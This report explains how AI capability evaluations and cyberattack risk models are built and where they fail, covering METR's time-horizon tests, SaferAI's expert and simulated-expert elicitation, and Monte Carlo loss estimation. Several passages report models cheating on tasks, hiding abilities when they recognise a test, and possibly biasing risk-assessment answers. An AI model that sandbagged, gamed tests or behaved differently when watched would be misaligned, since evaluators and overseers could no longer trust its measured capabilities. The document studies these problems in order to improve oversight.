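A larger sample makes a test's result more precise, but the test may not measure what the threat modellers need to know. The most familiar problem is weak elicitation, in which the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. They may give it worse tools, fewer attempts or less computing power than its users will have, all of which make the score too low. A model with a 10 percent chance of finding a working attack has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in ten independent attempts, so a single-attempt test would greatly understate its value to a criminal who can easily check whether an attack works. METR tries to limit the problem by choosing the agent's software on a separate set of practice tasks and checking that the agent did not run out of computing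 budget. These precautions reduce the bias by an unknown amount, because nobody can compare the score with the best that any user will ever achieve.

Saturation occurs when a model solves nearly everything in a test. The score then gives little indication of how much further the model's ability extends, so evaluators should treat it as a lower bound. METR's intervals have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they have widened as models have approached saturation. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is just under half the estimate, but the upper limit is 5.5 times the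 estimate because the test contained too few very long tasks to rule out a much more capable model.

The result can also depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered when it was written, so solving one or two more would significantly lengthen a model's horizon. Many of those tasks were hacking competitions and machine-learning exercises. Developers deliberately train these skills, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. METR's note similarly argues that because developers can train on any task that a computer can mark automatically, test results tend to overstate performance on real work.

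Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the model's training data, also inflates the score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model must find and exploit a security flaw in a piece of code. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may recall the solution. If it was only published online, the model can look it up. Either way, the test measures the ability to exploit known flaws rather than discover new ones. Turning off internet access removes one source of answers but makes the test less realistic, since attackers can go online. Even if evaluators can't fix this, they can tell the threat modellers which of the two abilities the score measures.

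Developers can sometimes check for contamination by removing the questions that a model seems to have memorised and scoring it again on the rest. *Section 6*, a third party's summary of part of Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model's results on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, held up however strictly the company filtered the problems. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination. Dropping the benchmark was reasonable, but it leaves a gap in coverage that the next team needs to know about.

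A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. If it hides an ability, its capability score will be too low. When METR tested GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating, which would have made the score too high if METR had counted them as successes. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A review of this kind depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answer.

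Later models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic audits its models' behaviour in simulated situations and uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model regards the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour, so readers cannot use the 43 percent to correct the audit's findings. Because the figure comes from tests of conduct, it also does not measure how often a model conceals its capabilities.

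Some of these biases raise the score and others lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A test can have heavy contamination and good elicitation, or the reverse, and the balance will change from one model to the next.

### Where measurement stood in 2026

In May 2026, METR warned on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. In its June summary, METR (2026) reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks" and would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

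METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably carry out multi-week frontier research projects without human help. It based this on other evidence: the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and seemed roughly in line with the existing trend. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. A threat modeller who received only the conclusion would probably assume that the model had failed a sufficiently hard test, not realising that the test was too easy.

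By September METR was relying mainly on the developer's information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's own scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one of its staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access, and these played a supporting role. Using more benchmarks reduces sampling error, but all 212 scores came from one company and may share the same elicitation or contamination errors. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

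METR published an expanded set of measurements on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks raise the level of ability that the test can measure. The open-ended ones help correct for automatically marked tasks favouring the skills that models have practised most, but they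 require human judges, whose disagreements add a new source of uncertainty.

### What the evaluators should pass on

For the 40 hacking tasks, a usable hand-over could fit on half a page. The test conditions and biases in this version are invented.

| Item | What the evaluators write |
|---|---|
| Result | The model solved 16 of 40 tasks. The threshold is 50 percent. |
| Interval | 25 to 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This covers sampling error only. With a uniform prior, there is about a 10 percent chance that the true rate is at or above the threshold. |
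| Test conditions | One attempt per task, standard hacking tools, no internet access, and a fixed computing budget that the model exhausted on six tasks. |
| Known biases | Too low, because users will have internet access and unlimited attempts. Possibly too high, because three tasks resemble published exercises. |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. |

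The threat modellers can see from the words "sampling error only" which doubts they still have to allow for. Without that label, they might ignore the weak elicitation or count it twice. The evaluators can state the direction of a bias even when they cannot estimate its size. Here, the missing internet access probably matters more than the three familiar tasks, and the evaluators should say so if they have evidence for it.

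When a risk label changes, it can also be unclear whether the estimate has changed or only the confidence in it. Anthropic raised its label for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The next team would need to respond differently to a higher central estimate than to a wider interval around the same estimate.

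The description of the test conditions should include the test's purpose. In its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had gathered evidence about the model's effect on AI research and had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the summary does not establish compliance. Gekker and colleagues recommend that evaluators first know which decision depends on the test, and that experts agree on the threshold while designing the test, before there is a result. Agreeing on a threshold does not settle what to decide when it lies inside the interval.

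A capability evaluation needs an expiry date because models and the ways of using them change. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max applied its forecast to the following six months, provided that progress did not depart sharply from the trend. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow 2.6-fold in six months, so even an accurate forecast has to allow for that much growth. Progress can also be faster. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a measured horizon more than twice as long, although the uncertainty intervals for the two measurements overlap widely.

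Some findings are out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. In the meantime, it completed another assessment with much more access to Anthropic's internal information, and in the summary METR refers readers to that assessment for its broader view.

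## Turning test scores into probabilities of real-world harm

Threat modellers receive a half-page report on 40 hacking tasks, with a score of 40 percent and a list of its weaknesses. They still need to know how often a criminal using the model would succeed against a real target, and hardly any data connect the two. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain this gap. Evaluators design tests that others can repeat and compare, so they usually use simple, controlled conditions. Risk modellers need numbers for attackers who adapt and targets that differ from one another. Assessors therefore ask experts to estimate how test scores relate to real-world success, which Jackson and colleagues regard as partly a way to compensate for the tests' shortcomings.

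### From the hardest solvable task to a risk factor

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the nine cyberattack models, has published a detailed procedure for this step. Murray and colleagues first choose an indicator, which for now means a benchmark. They want one that current models have not saturated, that other researchers trust, that is relevant to the attack, and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. After looking at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, they kept two. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has about 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

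Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so the modellers had a language model rank its tasks by difficulty in four ways, then merged the rankings.

The modellers then pick about five tasks, ranging from easy to hard. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI can solve, and to estimate how likely a certain kind of criminal group would be to complete a certain step of an attack with that AI's help. A task counts as the hardest an AI can solve if the AI succeeds more than nine times in ten on it and on every easier task, and usually fails on anything harder. The answers give about five points on a curve, and the modellers can interpolate between them.

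In the fraud example, suppose that experts put a criminal's chance of success at 1 percent if the hardest task the AI can do is the third of five, and at 3 percent if it is the fourth. For a model halfway between, a straight line gives the developer's figure of 2 percent, while a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 1.7 percent. The difference is small compared with the developer's interval of 0.67 to 6 percent, but any smooth line could mislead if the chance of success jumps somewhere between two tasks. Experts who discussed how attackers first break into a network expected such a jump, with little change before or after it.

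Placing a real model on the curve is awkward because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. In an example from Murray and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex solved five of 47 BountyBench tasks. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The modellers added the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing else, although it had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones.

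The modellers calculated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve Cybench tasks up to one that had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes. However, the human experts had considered only five of the tasks, and the modellers rounded down to the nearest of these, which had taken 11 minutes. The risk model therefore used the experts' answers about a considerably weaker AI. Interpolation would have reduced the error.

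All of these answers assume that the criminals have unrestricted access to the AI. Anyone who later adjusts the estimate for safeguards needs to know this, or they might count the safeguards twice or assume the experts had already accounted for them.

### Four questions in two rounds

SaferAI collects the experts' answers using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons as a group, and each gives a second, private estimate. The modellers combine these second estimates. In the cyber study, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion.

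For each combination of risk factor and benchmark task, an expert gives a best guess, the low and high ends of a plausible range, and their confidence in that range. Letting experts choose their own range and then state their confidence in it tends to reduce overconfidence, but it also means that readers can't interpret the range without knowing the stated confidence.

Suppose an expert in the fraud example gives a middle estimate of 2 percent and is 70 percent confident that the true value lies between 1 and 4 percent. If the distribution is lognormal, the 90 percent interval is 0.67 to 6 percent, which is the interval the developer uses. A colleague who mistook 1 to 4 percent for the 90 percent interval would understate the uncertainty as a factor of 2 in either direction instead of a factor of 3.

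The protocol requires a lot of work. SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the company's files, steal data and demand payment. The scenario had ten risk factors with five tasks each, which meant 50 sets of answers from every expert in each round. To save time, the modellers skipped factors that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

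The nine experts disagreed more about quantities as the task they imagined an AI solving got harder. Their disagreement about probabilities started smaller and stayed at a similar level. Murray and colleagues think the ceiling of 1 on probabilities may explain both patterns. But that ceiling has little effect on unlikely events. The 2 percent chance of success in the fraud example would have to be 50 times higher to reach it, so the finding gives the developer no reason to narrow the range around that estimate.

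The experts also differed in how well their ranges reflected their disagreement with the group. Someone whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to doubt it and give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, whose ranges were hardly any wider where the others disagreed. The mean was 0.38. This correlation measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

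Some answers also looked like plain mistakes. One expert, who may have overlooked the baseline estimate for attackers without AI, gave a value only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to a certain factor, as if the AI's ability made no difference. In a group of nine, one such answer can noticeably shift the average.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asking it to answer as each of them. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower.

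The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model with different instructions. Their combined risk estimate had a narrower spread, especially for highly capable AI. The human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes when they considered more capable AI, but the simulated experts did not. They sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones.

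A range that is too narrow can reduce the estimated risk as well as the stated uncertainty. In two scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that giving attackers a current AI appeared to lower the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts had also replaced some wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the fraud example, the median number of criminals is 100 and the mean is 125. If a simulated expert kept the median but narrowed the uncertainty from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the mean would fall to 103.

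In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They removed one AI agent's score from a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while using the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Although the panels' best guesses were quite good, their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. If the errors follow a bell curve, those ranges would have to be 1.3 to 3.2 times as wide to serve as 90 percent intervals.

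When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates on two of the three benchmarks no longer rose with the true scores. The panels evidently relied on what they knew about particular AI models. That knowledge helps predict one test score from others, but it may be less useful for predicting how often criminals will succeed, and those predictions can't be checked against known answers.

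Using AI to estimate the risks of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. Strategic bias would be hard to tell apart from an honest low estimate. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study did give low estimates of quantities, but their written reasons suggest that this came from doubt that an AI trained to solve competition puzzles would be much use in a real attack, rather than from strategy. Some of the human experts had similar doubts. Even without strategic bias, a model that underrates AI capabilities will make the same mistake in every factor it estimates.

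### When experts answer different questions

Two experts may give different probabilities because they have different events in mind. One step in the ransomware scenario was lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one computer spreads to others on the network. The human experts pointed out that an attacker could do this by exploiting software flaws or by tricking employees, and that even an AI with modest technical skills might help with the second. They found it hard to give one probability for both methods.

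Combining such answers can produce an estimate for an attack that no expert had in mind. Suppose half the experts picture a method with a 30 percent chance of success at the first step and a 10 percent chance at the second. The other half picture a method with a 3 percent chance at the first step and an 80 percent chance at the second. The experts nearly agree on the overall chance of success, which is 3 percent for the first method and 2.4 percent for the second. But if the modellers average each step before multiplying, they get 16.5 percent × 45 percent, or 7.4 percent. SaferAI avoids this error by keeping each expert's answers together when it combines the estimates, which works as long as each expert pictures the same method throughout.

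Rewording the question sometimes removes the disagreement. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with simulated panels, the panels' answers to one question differed systematically from the human ones. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous about what to assume. Someone who saw only the numbers would have mistaken this ambiguity for uncertainty about ransomware. The gap closed after the researchers clarified the wording and ran the panels again.

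Experts may also think the benchmark task is a poor guide to the step they have to estimate. The last part of a ransomware attack is getting the victim to pay, and many of the experts found it hard to judge from coding and hacking tasks whether an AI would help with that. Some argued that earlier AI models that were good at coding were usually good at writing and negotiating too, but that newer training methods had weakened the link. This is a serious problem for the fraud example, because fraud depends heavily on persuasion and SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for manipulating people.

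Even a relevant benchmark may have its tasks in the wrong order for a given step. The experts thought the fourth of the five BountyBench tasks might be more informative than the fifth about breaking into a network, because its flaw was closer to the kind an attacker would use. But the method assumes that an AI with a higher limit is always at least as useful.

Experts who think a task is irrelevant still have to answer the four questions about it. Some may give a wide range, while others may give a narrow one near the baseline, which looks like confidence that the AI makes no difference. A fifth question asking how relevant the task is would at least record their doubt.

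### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Assessors can avoid mapping test scores to probabilities of harm by asking experts about the harm directly. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, from which IDEA derives. In Delphi, experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's views.

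In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters for numerical risk estimates. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability. One of those was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

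A broad question lets experts use everything they know, including routes to harm that no modeller has listed. But the answer reveals little about why the risk rises fivefold, which safeguard would reduce it most, or how a new test result should change it. Murray and colleagues prefer narrower questions partly for these reasons, and partly because they think people estimate a small, self-contained quantity more accurately than one that combines many influences.

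Critics object that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the model that combines them. Suppose two experts accept all four medians in the fraud example, which the formula turns into an annual loss of $20 million. One expects banks to tighten their checks after the first losses and cut the annual damage to $10 million, well below the developer's $40 million threshold. The other expects the first successes to attract more criminals and raise it to $60 million, well above the threshold. A survey of the four factors would show only that the experts agree. The critics argue that if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, the modellers have left out something important, and the consensus on the parts makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

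SaferAI replies that experts may disagree about a total because they are imagining different attacks. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to consider the same attack, so that any remaining disagreement is about the numbers. This defence is reasonable, but in SaferAI's own methodology, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts estimating a small component may also picture different mechanisms, whereas a broad question at least asks everyone about the same outcome.

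Older research gives some support for asking narrow questions. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 as evidence that estimating a quantity in parts works better than estimating it whole. SaferAI concedes that this may not hold for its own models. The studies also don't address the critics' main worry, which is that modellers may choose the wrong parts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that very detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, and thought the detail could give a false impression of accuracy.

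Asking the same experts both kinds of question would test this. SaferAI would like to do so and use the broad answers to check the detailed model, but has lacked the time and money. The comparison would be useful even if neither answer were accurate. If the four factors produced an estimate of $20 million for the fraud developer and the same experts' direct estimates centred on $60 million, the developer would know to look for a missing influence before trusting either figure.

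### Measuring the difference in people

In an uplift study, researchers replace some of this judgement with observation by randomly choosing which volunteers may use the AI. The result reflects factors that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether people ask the AI the right questions and notice when it is wrong.

The result still has a wide confidence interval unless the study is large. Suppose the fraud developer recruits 200 volunteers to attempt a simulated fraud. Ten of the 100 without the AI succeed, compared with 15 of the 100 with it. The AI seems to raise the chance of success by half, but the 95 percent interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.7 to 3.2. The study is therefore compatible with an AI that hinders fraudsters and with one that triples their success rate. With 800 volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.03 to 2.2.

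A trial needs even more people when success is rare. If 2 percent of volunteers succeed without help, the developer would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the AI had doubled the rate. Researchers can use fewer people by testing an easier task or a single step, but experts must then judge how success at that task relates to success at the whole crime. Biology studies cannot avoid this kind of judgement, because researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous work.

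Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite government hackers attacking espionage targets, or measure the effect of an AI that does not exist yet. Their mapping from benchmark tasks can at least produce an estimate for a future model.

Uplift studies may nevertheless become more important as criminals adopt AI. Historical records currently give modellers some idea of how often attacks succeed without AI, but Jackson and colleagues expect records of such attacks to become harder to obtain as AI becomes part of ordinary operations. Recruiting people to work without AI may then be the only way to measure the baseline. Uplift studies could also be used to test the experts' judgments. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions of the results of cybersecurity uplift studies in advance, so that their mapping can be compared with outcomes the experts had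 not seen.

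## Combining the stages by Monte Carlo simulation

The fraud developer now has a range for each of its four factors. It can combine them into a single range for the annual loss by adding the variances of the factors' logarithms, because the factors are independent and lognormal. Most threat models are less convenient, and there is usually no such shortcut if the formula includes a limit on how many payments a bank can check or two alternative ways into a network. Monte Carlo simulation, one of the methods proposed for the toxic gas calculations, works for almost any formula that a computer can evaluate.

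### The procedure

1. Write the formula that links the stages. Here it is actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success.
2. Give each input a distribution. The fraud example has four lognormal curves with medians of 100, 10, 2 percent and $1 million, each uncertain by a factor of 3.
3. Draw one value of each input at random from its distribution.
4. Put the four values into the formula and record the result.
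5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.
6. Read off the mean of the results, their percentiles and the share that exceeds the threshold.

The first three draws might look like this:

| Draw | Criminals | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 14 | 3.1% | $0.8 million | $21 million |
| 2 | 210 | 8 | 4.5% | $1.5 million | $113 million |
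| 3 | 85 | 5 | 1.2% | $2.1 million | $11 million |

Only the second exceeds the $40 million threshold. Over many thousands of draws, about 30 percent of the results exceed it, so a model that seemed to pass at half the limit has about a 30 percent chance of being over it. The mean of the results is about $49 million, and their 5th and 95th percentiles are $2.2 million and $180 million.

The developer can check the 30 percent by algebra. The threshold is twice the median loss, so its natural logarithm is ln 2, or 0.693, above the middle of the bell curve. The logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 1.34, so the threshold lies 0.693 ÷ 1.34, or 0.52, standard deviations above the middle, and 30 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. This kind of check is worth running on a simplified formula before adding complications, because a simulation with a mistake can still produce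 a plausible-looking distribution.

The simulated share is an estimate from a sample, and its standard error follows the same formula as that of a test score. In 19 runs out of 20, 1,000 draws would give a figure within about 3 percentage points of the true 30 percent, and 10,000 draws within about 1 point. The mean takes more draws to estimate precisely because a few very large losses contribute so much to it. Its margin of error would be about $7 million after 1,000 draws and $2 million after 10,000. Rare outcomes need the most draws. Only about five results in 10,000 would exceed $1.62 billion, too few to estimate that probability well. The number of draws needed depends on the spread of the result and the rarity of the outcome, not on how many inputs the formula has.

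In *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), the EPA asks assessors to report how stable both the middle and the upper tail of their results are. The simplest way to check is to rerun the simulation with different random numbers. If each run is slow, the EPA recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice, so the extremes are represented and fewer runs give the same precision.

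More draws do not reduce the developer's uncertainty about fraud. After a million draws, the 90 percent interval would be just as wide.

### From three numbers to a curve

An expert typically provides three numbers: a best guess and two percentiles. SaferAI treats the best guess as the mode, the single most likely value, because research on elicitation suggests that this is what people tend to report. Murray and colleagues point out that combining modes directly is statistically unsound. However, the mode and two percentiles are enough to fit a distribution that the simulation can sample from.

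For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies entirely between 0 and 1. A lognormal curve can stray above 1. This hardly matters for a 2 percent chance of success, but if the median were 60 percent and the uncertainty a factor of 3, about 22 percent of the draws would be impossible values. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with its peak at the mode *m*:

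mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

The computer adjusts *a* and *b* until the curve's percentiles match the expert's range as closely as possible.

These choices can matter a great deal. Suppose the fraud developer has the numbers 33, 100 and 300 for the criminals, and equivalent numbers for the other three factors, but no record of what the experts meant by them. The table compares three interpretations of these numbers, each applied to all four factors.

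| Reading of 33, 100 and 300 | Curve | Mean annual loss | Chance of exceeding $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile, median, 95th percentile | Lognormal | $49 million | 30% |
| 5th percentile, most likely value, 95th percentile | PERT | $95 million | 56% |
| Minimum, most likely value, maximum | PERT | $45 million | 41% |

The second reading treats 100 as the most likely number of criminals. With a long upper tail, this puts the median at about 136 and nearly doubles the mean. The third reading allows no more than 300 criminals. It gives the lowest mean of the three, but a greater chance of exceeding the threshold than the first. The fraud example specifies medians, so its answer remains 30 percent, but a developer who had asked only for a "best guess" could not tell which row to use.

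The EPA guidance requires assessors to explain and justify each distribution. PBL's *Guidance on application*, a restatement of the EPA's principles by the Dutch environmental assessment agency, suggests asking whether there is a "mechanistic basis" for the choice. A lognormal curve has one when the quantity is the product of many influences, as the damage from a fraud might be. Often, though, assessors choose a curve only because it is convenient. *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques* (Burmaster and Anderson, 1994) calls for assessments to distinguish explicitly between assumptions and data, and the shape of a curve fitted to three expert guesses is an assumption.

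### One loop or two

The procedure above has one loop, and all of its randomness represents lack of knowledge. Each draw is one possible version of the facts, and the result is the average annual loss if that version is true. Actual losses would vary around that average from year to year by chance. To include this variation, the developer can put a second loop inside the first. The outer loop draws the four factors, and the inner loop holds them fixed while it simulates many individual years. The National Academies committee calls this two-stage Monte Carlo analysis.

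The inner loop makes little difference in the fraud example because chance variation is comparatively small. The chance that next year's loss exceeds $40 million is also about 30 percent, if individual losses do not vary too widely.

For rare disasters, however, the two loops can give very different chances of exceeding the same loss. Suppose the threat is a single $1 billion fraud with about a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and the 90 percent interval for that chance runs from 0.67 to 6 percent. The median expected loss is again $20 million a year. In the outer loop, there is a 15 percent chance that the expected loss is above $40 million. In the inner loop, the actual loss exceeds $40 million in only about 2.5 percent of years, but in those years it is $1 billion. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who is told only "the chance of exceeding $40 million" can't tell whether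 it refers to the expected loss or the actual loss.

The EPA asks assessors to keep the two kinds of variation separate where possible. It also recommends starting with a simple analysis, such as a cautious screening estimate, and adding sophistication only where it would improve the decision. When assessors run a simulation, the EPA wants them to publish enough detail for others to reproduce it and, if possible, to report the ordinary point estimate alongside the distribution, so that readers can compare the result with older assessments that gave only a single number.

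### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI's nine cyber models are among the first attempts to apply these methods systematically to AI risk. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to elite state hackers who steal secrets. The scenarios in between cover data theft, the sale of access to company networks, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity utilities. Each model multiplies the same four factors as the fraud example, but calculates the chance of success from separate steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through the network.

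If the attacker must succeed at every step, the model uses the AND formula:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, it uses the OR formula:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With chances of 30 and 20 percent, the AND rule gives 6 percent and the OR rule gives 44 percent. A third rule covers attackers who can try only one of the methods. The OR rule assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently, but the AND rule doesn't need that assumption here because the experts estimate the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one.

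Murray and colleagues publish the full working for ransomware attacks on small companies without AI. The attack has nine steps that might fail. The most likely chances include 60 percent for breaking in, 50 percent for running malicious code and 80 percent for encrypting the victim's files. Although no step has less than an even chance, all nine together succeed only 6.4 percent of the time. The point estimate is then:

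10 criminal groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The paper describes this as a simple multiplication rather than a simulation. It uses the most likely value of each input, and several inputs have long upper tails. For example, the number of groups has a most likely value of 10 and a 90 percent range of 1 to 40, and a PERT curve fitted to those numbers has a mean of about 18. The expected loss is therefore probably well above $102 million.

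For each draw, the computer chooses one expert at random and samples every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's assumptions together and preserves any general tendency to optimism or pessimism. Suppose one fraud expert puts every factor at half the developer's median and another puts every factor at double. The first expects a loss of $1.25 million and the second $320 million, for an average of about $161 million. If the computer chose an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine low values with high ones, and the average would be only $49 million.

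When every expert gets an equal share of the draws, one extreme answer can dominate the mean. If eight experts expected a loss of $20 million and the ninth expected $1 billion, the mean would be $129 million. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' results were so skewed that the mean was above the 75th percentile. Readers therefore need to see the percentiles as well as the mean.

For the same scenario, simulated experts gave the following annual losses with AI, based on 100,000 draws:

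| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million for attackers without AI, because the first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of most likely inputs. Their similarity is therefore not evidence that AI made no difference. The proper comparison is between the means of two simulated distributions.

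On that measure, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur fraudster, whom it could help research victims and write personalised emails. An AI that could solve every benchmark task increased the estimates further. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. For ransomware attacks on small companies, human experts also took part, and they expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

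In almost every model, the loss distribution became wider and flatter as AI capability rose. Murray and colleagues attribute this to a growing risk of extreme outcomes, but part of the widening is arithmetic, because doubling every possible loss also doubles the dollar differences between them. Measured as a ratio, the simulated experts' range in the table narrows from about 200-fold to 96-fold. The human experts' answers are better evidence for this explanation, since their distributions grew heavier tails even after the researchers adjusted for the difference in scale.

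### Why adding AI lowered some estimates

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons.

The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, though they expected only a slight effect on elite state hackers. But small reductions compound when the factors are multiplied. If AI reduced each of four factors by 5 percent, the expected loss would fall by 19 percent.

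The second reason is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges they had seen. This lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same or rises, and it is unrelated to whether AI helps attackers.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose simulated experts believe that AI raises the median of each factor in the fraud example by 10 percent, but give ranges that are uncertain by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The median annual loss rises from $20 million to $29 million, while the mean falls from $49 million to $33 million. Someone comparing only the means would conclude that AI had reduced the expected loss by a third, although every expert had said it made each factor worse.

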